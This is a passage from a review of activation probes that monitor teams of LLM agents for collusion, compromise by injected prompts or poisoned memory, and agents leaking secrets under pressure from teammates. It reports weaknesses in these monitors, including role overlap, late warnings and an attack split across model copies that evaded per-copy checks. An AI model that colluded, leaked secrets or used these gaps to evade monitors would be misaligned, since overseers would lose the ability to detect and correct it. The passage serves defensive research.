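The swapping test described earlier is better evidence that an agent uses what it represents, because swapping the "negative" and "hot" directions in the card game's receiver changed how it interpreted its partner's signal. But the test didn't cover words like "mislead", so it can't show that representing them causes collusion.

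J-PACT detected collusion on the committee tasks with an average AUROC of 0.921 across four models, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled collusion. On the card game the two were about equal, at 0.991 and 0.999. J-PACT's AUROC on the committee tasks rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three.

### Agents with different roles

On NARCBench's work tasks, J-PACT's AUROC fell to 0.519, barely better than guessing, while the trained probes reached 0.729. J-PACT assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so that only collusion gives two of them a distinctive similarity. Software teams often break this assumption. A coder and a tester working on the login repair would both represent the expiry check and its boundary cases, while the planner and the deployer would represent schedules and servers. The coder and tester would therefore look suspicious because their work overlaps.

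J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent in the work tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, since J-PACT reached 0.78 with just one round of the committee tasks.

A company might try comparing each coder-tester pair with coder-tester pairs from honest projects, instead of with the rest of the pair's own team. That would require projects known to be honest. Molinari and Bettineschi leave teams whose agents have different roles to future work.

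### Compromised agents

Activations may also reveal that an attacker has corrupted an agent. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, present AcMAS, which checks each agent against a record of normal behaviour and so doesn't need to know who works with whom. They scale activations from normal runs to length 1 and average them to get a normal direction μ. For a new activation h, the deviation is

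δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

The cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. AcMAS flags an agent if its deviation δ exceeds 0.12. If μ were (1, 0), an activation of (0.96, 0.28) would have a deviation of 0.04 and pass, while (0.8, 0.6) would have a deviation of 0.2 and be flagged.

The attacks included disguised malicious prompts, misleading tool results and false information in agents' memories. The researchers scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of compromised agents caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. When agents acted in fixed rounds, AcMAS scored 0.94, compared with 0.72 for baselines that model the network of messages between agents. When agents worked at their own pace, as coding agents often do, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the baselines scored 0.38.

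AcMAS gave false alarms on 4–7% of normal cases. At 5%, a team of 80 honest agents would have about four false alarms each time the system checked everyone. When AcMAS flags an agent, it steers the agent's activations back towards the normal direction and has it answer again, which makes a false alarm less disruptive than removing the agent would. With this correction, attacks succeeded 2–5% of the time, down from 85–91% with no defence, and about 98% of tasks still produced a final output, whether or not it was right.

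Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detector, whose code is not public, and tested it on their committees. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, compared with 19% of agents with no special instructions. Although Xu and colleagues designed the detector for a different task, these results suggest that it mostly responds to what an agent has read. An alarm could still warn a security team that an attack has reached an agent, but it would be poor evidence that the agent had gone along with the attack.

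### The moment a recruited agent gives in

A team can also go wrong because one agent keeps pressing another to break a rule. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested whether a probe can detect when the second agent is about to give in. This target agent holds a secret, such as a password for deploying software, and has been told never to share it. A teammate keeps asking for the secret, for up to 20 rounds. In some runs the target refuses throughout, and in others it discloses the secret after several refusals.

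The probe reads the target's activations just before the target starts to write. Every comparison is between model calls from the same scenario and round, so the pressure can't explain the result. On Qwen3-32B, with its written reasoning switched off, the detectors performed as follows on new runs.

| Detector | AUROC | Leaks caught | Harmless calls flagged in runs where the target refused |
|---|---|---|---|
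| Probe | 0.98 | 31 of 38 (82%) | 5.5% |
| Text monitor with no training on the task | 0.75 | 10 of 38 (26%) | 4.8% |

Raghav also trained a word-count classifier on the same labelled calls as the probe. Its AUROC was 0.96, too close to the probe's 0.98 to tell which was better. Most of the probe's lead over the untrained monitor therefore came from training on the labels, and reading activations added little. On GPT-OSS-20B, which does reason before answering, a probe on the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 14 of 26 leaks.

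The warning comes very late. In the development runs on Qwen, the AUROC was 0.96 for whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53 for whether the run would ever leak. An overseer could therefore hold back a leaking message before teammates read it, but couldn't identify early which agent would eventually leak.

Stopping the agent at every alarm would be too disruptive, because 59% of the runs in which the target refused had at least one alarm. When the threshold was set to stop only about one in 20 of those runs, the probe caught 26% of the leaking runs. The probe also flagged nearly every permitted disclosure that came right after the target had read the secret. It mainly detects that the agent is about to disclose something, so a second check is still needed to determine whether the rules allow it.

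Raghav counted a leak only when the exact secret appeared in the output, so a simple text filter could have blocked every counted leak. A probe would be most useful when an agent rewords or encodes the secret, a case Raghav didn't test.

### Mixed and closed models

All of these methods require the activations of the agents they check. A customer who builds a team of agents from closed models therefore can't use these methods, but can still collect the team's messages, tool calls and code.

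Teams that mix models cause a further problem, because each model arranges its activations differently. In their imitation of the Hugging Face incident, Rose and colleagues applied probes trained on Qwen3-32B, which has 5,120 numbers per activation, to a model with 2,880. They had to shorten the probes to fit, and there is no reason to expect the number in a given position to mean the same thing in both models. They call the results exploratory.

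AcMAS avoids this by keeping a separate normal direction for each model. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split could also work on a mixed team if each model had its own probe and the company put the scores on a common scale. But the team would then be hardest to monitor in the models with the weakest probes, as with GPT-OSS-20B in the NARCBench results. Activation Alignment and J-PACT compare activations directly, so they need every agent to run on the same model.

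If a team combines Claude and Gemini agents, Anthropic can inspect only the Claude agents and Google only the Gemini ones. Neither could compute a score for the whole team unless they shared results. A provider might also not know which conversations belong to the same team. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies were working together. The customer running the team usually knows this and can give a text monitor all the agents' messages.
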